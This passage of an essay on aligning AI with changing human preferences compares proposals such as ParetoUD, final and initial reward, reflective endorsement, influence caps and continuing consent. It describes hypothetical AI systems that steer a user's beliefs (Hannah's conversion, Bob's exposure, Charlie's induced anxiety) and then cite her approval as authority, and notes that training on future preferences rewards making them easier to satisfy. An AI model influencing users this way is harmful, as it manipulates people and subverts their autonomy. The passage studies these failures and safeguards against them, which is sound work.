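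This counts against a simple formal version of CEV more than against CEV itself. The judge in the model rates events and the system's actions, but doesn't directly rate what Derek becomes. Carroll and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest letting a person rate changes from one set of values to another. Railton's A+ already does something similar, since he asks what to want for someone who will have to live with the result. An idealized Derek who took that into account might leave the actual Derek alone. But he might still choose poetry, since his ambition never depended on being happy, and the person who suffered for it would no longer have the ambition.

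### Asking every self the person could become

The test in ParetoUD does not require a designer to choose a judge. A policy passes if, for every reachable cognitive state θ,

EU(policy, judged by θ) ≥ EU(inaction, judged by θ)

where EU is the expected total of θ's ratings. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by one self's ratings and at least as good by all the others'. Each self compares the policy with inaction on its own scale. Nobody therefore has to convert one self's points into another's, which is a real advantage over any objective that adds up the ratings of different selves.

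The old Bob rates any exposure below being left alone, so every policy that includes exposure fails the test, and the system does nothing. Inaction always passes because it is at least as good as itself, even though the converted Bob rates it at −100 a step. The test therefore does not treat all the selves equally, and it favors the status quo in a way that perhaps none of them would endorse.

Carroll and colleagues wanted the test to permit good influence, because tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people. They concede that in many domains inaction may be the only option that passes. They suggest that developers who find no action that every self would accept should consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the test would probably result in inaction in most real situations and so trivializes the problem.

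The definition of "reachable" strengthens their objection because it includes every self that the system could bring about, even by manipulation. A pocket calculator can't change Hannah's values, so only the few selves she might become anyway need to approve what it does. A system persuasive enough to turn her into a Stalinist or a hermit would also have to satisfy those selves, so fewer policies pass as the system becomes more persuasive. Caution toward a very persuasive system is reasonable, but it is strange that Hannah's lessons depend on the approval of someone she would become only through an abuse that no one intends to commit.

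The test can also permit influence that looks bad. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him more anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Each of his possible selves rates two units at least as highly as one, so the policy passes. Carroll and colleagues list it among the policies that ParetoUD selects, though they find it hard to assess. At first Charlie is slightly disappointed with his day and rates it −1. Once he is anxious, he rates it −5, although he is drinking more. The test checks how each Charlie rates the extra water, but not whether it is better to be the calm Charlie or the anxious one.

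### Ratings from the later self, or a model that keeps up with her

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what it means to align an AI system with a person's preferences once those preferences change. They propose instead aligning a general-purpose assistant with standards for a good assistant that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. Such an assistant does not have to discover what an idealized Alice wants, just as a good pharmacist does not need a theory of each customer's true self.

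A role can include useful rules. For example, a ban on creating a desire in order to satisfy it would protect Bob without anyone having to choose between the two Bobs. The original question remains, because the people who negotiate the role must still decide what a good assistant does when Alice orders fast food after asking it to refuse such orders. But they can set a rule for that type of case, as people do for doctors and lawyers, and Alice can know the rule before she makes her first request.

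Kanwal and Tran reject the hidden target for a different reason. They think people form their preferences partly through dealing with other people, tools and media, so an AI system that asks Alice what she wants is already helping to shape her preferences. They therefore want limits on how a system may change a person, as well as better estimates of what she wants. Under one of their conditions, *reflective endorsement*, a policy is acceptable only if Alice's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, measured by her preferences at the end of the period, stays below some limit.

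This condition is close to final reward, used as a requirement rather than a goal, and the converted Bob would easily meet it. Kanwal and Tran also forbid the system from increasing factual errors that shape what a person wants, which would protect Bob if the theories are false. That condition would not help with Hannah's conversion, because atheists and believers disagree about what evidence would show that either is mistaken. Reflective endorsement also depends on when the period ends, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Hannah might be grateful for her faith after five years and regret it after ten.

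Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite error, an assistant that holds people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. In their mathematical model, changing circumstances pull a user's values in a new direction, while the assistant pulls them back toward its own, slightly outdated, model of her. If circumstances change at a steady pace and other people's influence is left out, she lags behind by

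(1 + α/λ) / w steps

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the fraction of the gap between its model and her actual values that it closes at each step, and w is the strength of the pull from her circumstances. With the default settings, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates its model five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag falls to 24 steps.

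The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Users keep relying on the assistant as long as its picture of them seems accurate, so when user and assistant are both out of date, the user has no reason to stop. The results come from equations and simulations and have not been tested on real users. The model assumes that some set of values best fits the circumstances at any given time, but Hannah and her atheist friends would dispute whether any such set exists.

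Tomašev and colleagues warn that updating quickly could make the assistant's picture of the user swing back and forth. That is likely if many people waver as much as those in the kidney-patient experiment. A fast assistant would also adopt Bob's new values as soon as it had converted him. A slow one would hold him to his old values, which is good for Bob but would be bad for someone who had grown out of a prejudice. The right speed depends on why the person changed, and the assistant has no way to tell under this model.

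### When the system helps to produce the person who approves

Suppose Hannah, still an atheist, asks an AI system to help her decide whether God exists, and later to act on her conclusion. The system chooses which books she reads and in what order, summarizes the objections, and tells her when she has heard the best of both sides. She comes to believe in God and approves of how the system helped her. The system then cites her approval as its authority to arrange her entry into a convent.

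In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the system is relying on final reward. It judges its actions by Hannah's cognitive state at the end, which is itself a result of those actions. The system need not intend to manipulate her. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's cognitive states develop under a policy with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing, so accidental side effects count.

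Training can make matters worse. Carroll and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reading list would leave Hannah with preferences the system can satisfy 60 percent of the time, and another with preferences it can satisfy 90 percent of the time. A system trained to satisfy her later preferences will learn to give her the second list, regardless of which list has the better arguments.

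Hannah would find the system's influence hard to notice. A soldier knows that combat changed him, but someone who reached a new view through conversation can state her reasons and remembers weighing them. She may sincerely say that nobody chose her future for her, even if a different order of books would have led her somewhere else. Her reasons may well be good. But the earlier test, varying the order of her reading and the company she kept, now points to the system, because it chose the order and was much of the company.

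Some evidence suggests that AI systems can influence people in this way. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite Costello and others (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, an effect that lasted at least two months. The second result is Bob's case in reverse, and most people would welcome it. Both studies concern opinions about particular matters, and neither shows that an AI changed anyone's core preferences.

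Even a system that only forecasts Hannah's reflection, without interfering with her, depends on choices about which Hannah to start from, what she reads and how long she studies. If the designers don't make those choices, the system will. If two books would leave Hannah with different values depending on which she read first, a system that can choose the order can choose between two principals, and can truthfully report that whichever one it chose approves.

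A partial remedy is for the system to extrapolate from Hannah as she was when she first asked for help, so that it gains nothing by changing her later. This is initial reward with an idealized version of that earlier Hannah as the judge. It can lock her in, because if the actual Hannah spends ten years among nuns and learns something the extrapolation missed, she can't correct it.

Another remedy is to have one system guide a person's reflection and a different one act on the result. Courts are suspicious of a will that benefits the lawyer who drafted it, and people could be similarly suspicious of a system that guides someone's reflection and then acts on the result or is rewarded for it. Separating these roles would remove the guide's motive to steer the person, but the guide would still influence her, just as a disinterested teacher affects what a student comes to value.

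### Consent, a way back and limits on influence

The simplest safeguard is to keep asking the actual person. Carroll and colleagues describe a formal version, in which the system plans ahead using the person's present ratings and replans at every step. The old Bob rejects exposure each time, so the system never converts him. The assistant pushes the ambitious Derek into poetry but stops once he hates it. That is clearly better for him than the initial reward objective, under which the assistant would push him indefinitely.

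Continuing consent does not help Bob once he has been converted, and it doesn't prevent the kind of drift that made Gandhi a murderer through a series of pills, each of which he found acceptable. Consent is also weaker when the system asking for it has spent the past month shaping the person who answers. It would protect people better if the system also had to disclose where it expected the whole course to lead. If Hannah at thirty knows that most of her simulated selves become nuns, she can refuse the first book for a reason she might no longer have by the tenth.

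Reversibility protects people from mistakes that consent did not catch. Kanwal and Tran propose that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should prefer actions that keep her options open. For them, those options include changing her beliefs and preferences as well as her circumstances. A convent that Hannah is free to leave satisfies only part of this, because she may no longer be able to want to leave.

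Reversibility could also be a test of whether a change is a person's own. In Bob's example, a single step without exposure restores his old self, which suggests that his new opinions depended on continued exposure. If Hannah's faith survived a year without the system, she would have better evidence that it was her own. That evidence would be far from conclusive, because some manipulation has lasting effects, and a sound conclusion can fade when nobody reminds us of the argument for it.

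Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting influence directly. They cap the gap, at each time, between the person's expected preferences and what those preferences would have been under a baseline policy, and they also limit the sum of the gaps over all steps. As written, the cap limits how far her expected preferences can be from the baseline, though they describe it only as a limit on the speed of change. If Hannah would have stayed at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the cap is 5, the system can never move her expected position above 55, however small its steps. This prevents a larger drift even if she would have consented to each step.

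If preferences are numbers on a scale, the formula compares only averages. A system equally likely to move Hannah to 90 or to 10 would pass because it leaves her expected position at 50. Comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes would fix this.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor could be what a human tutor would do, and they admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The limit also ignores the direction of change, so one strict enough to save Bob could also forbid the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories.

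A modest cap would forbid an AI system from leading the actual Hannah through anything like five centuries of reflection. It would not forbid the system from predicting what she would think at the end and telling her. She would judge the forecast by her current values and could reject it. But hearing it would also influence her, and under these rules that influence would count toward the cap.
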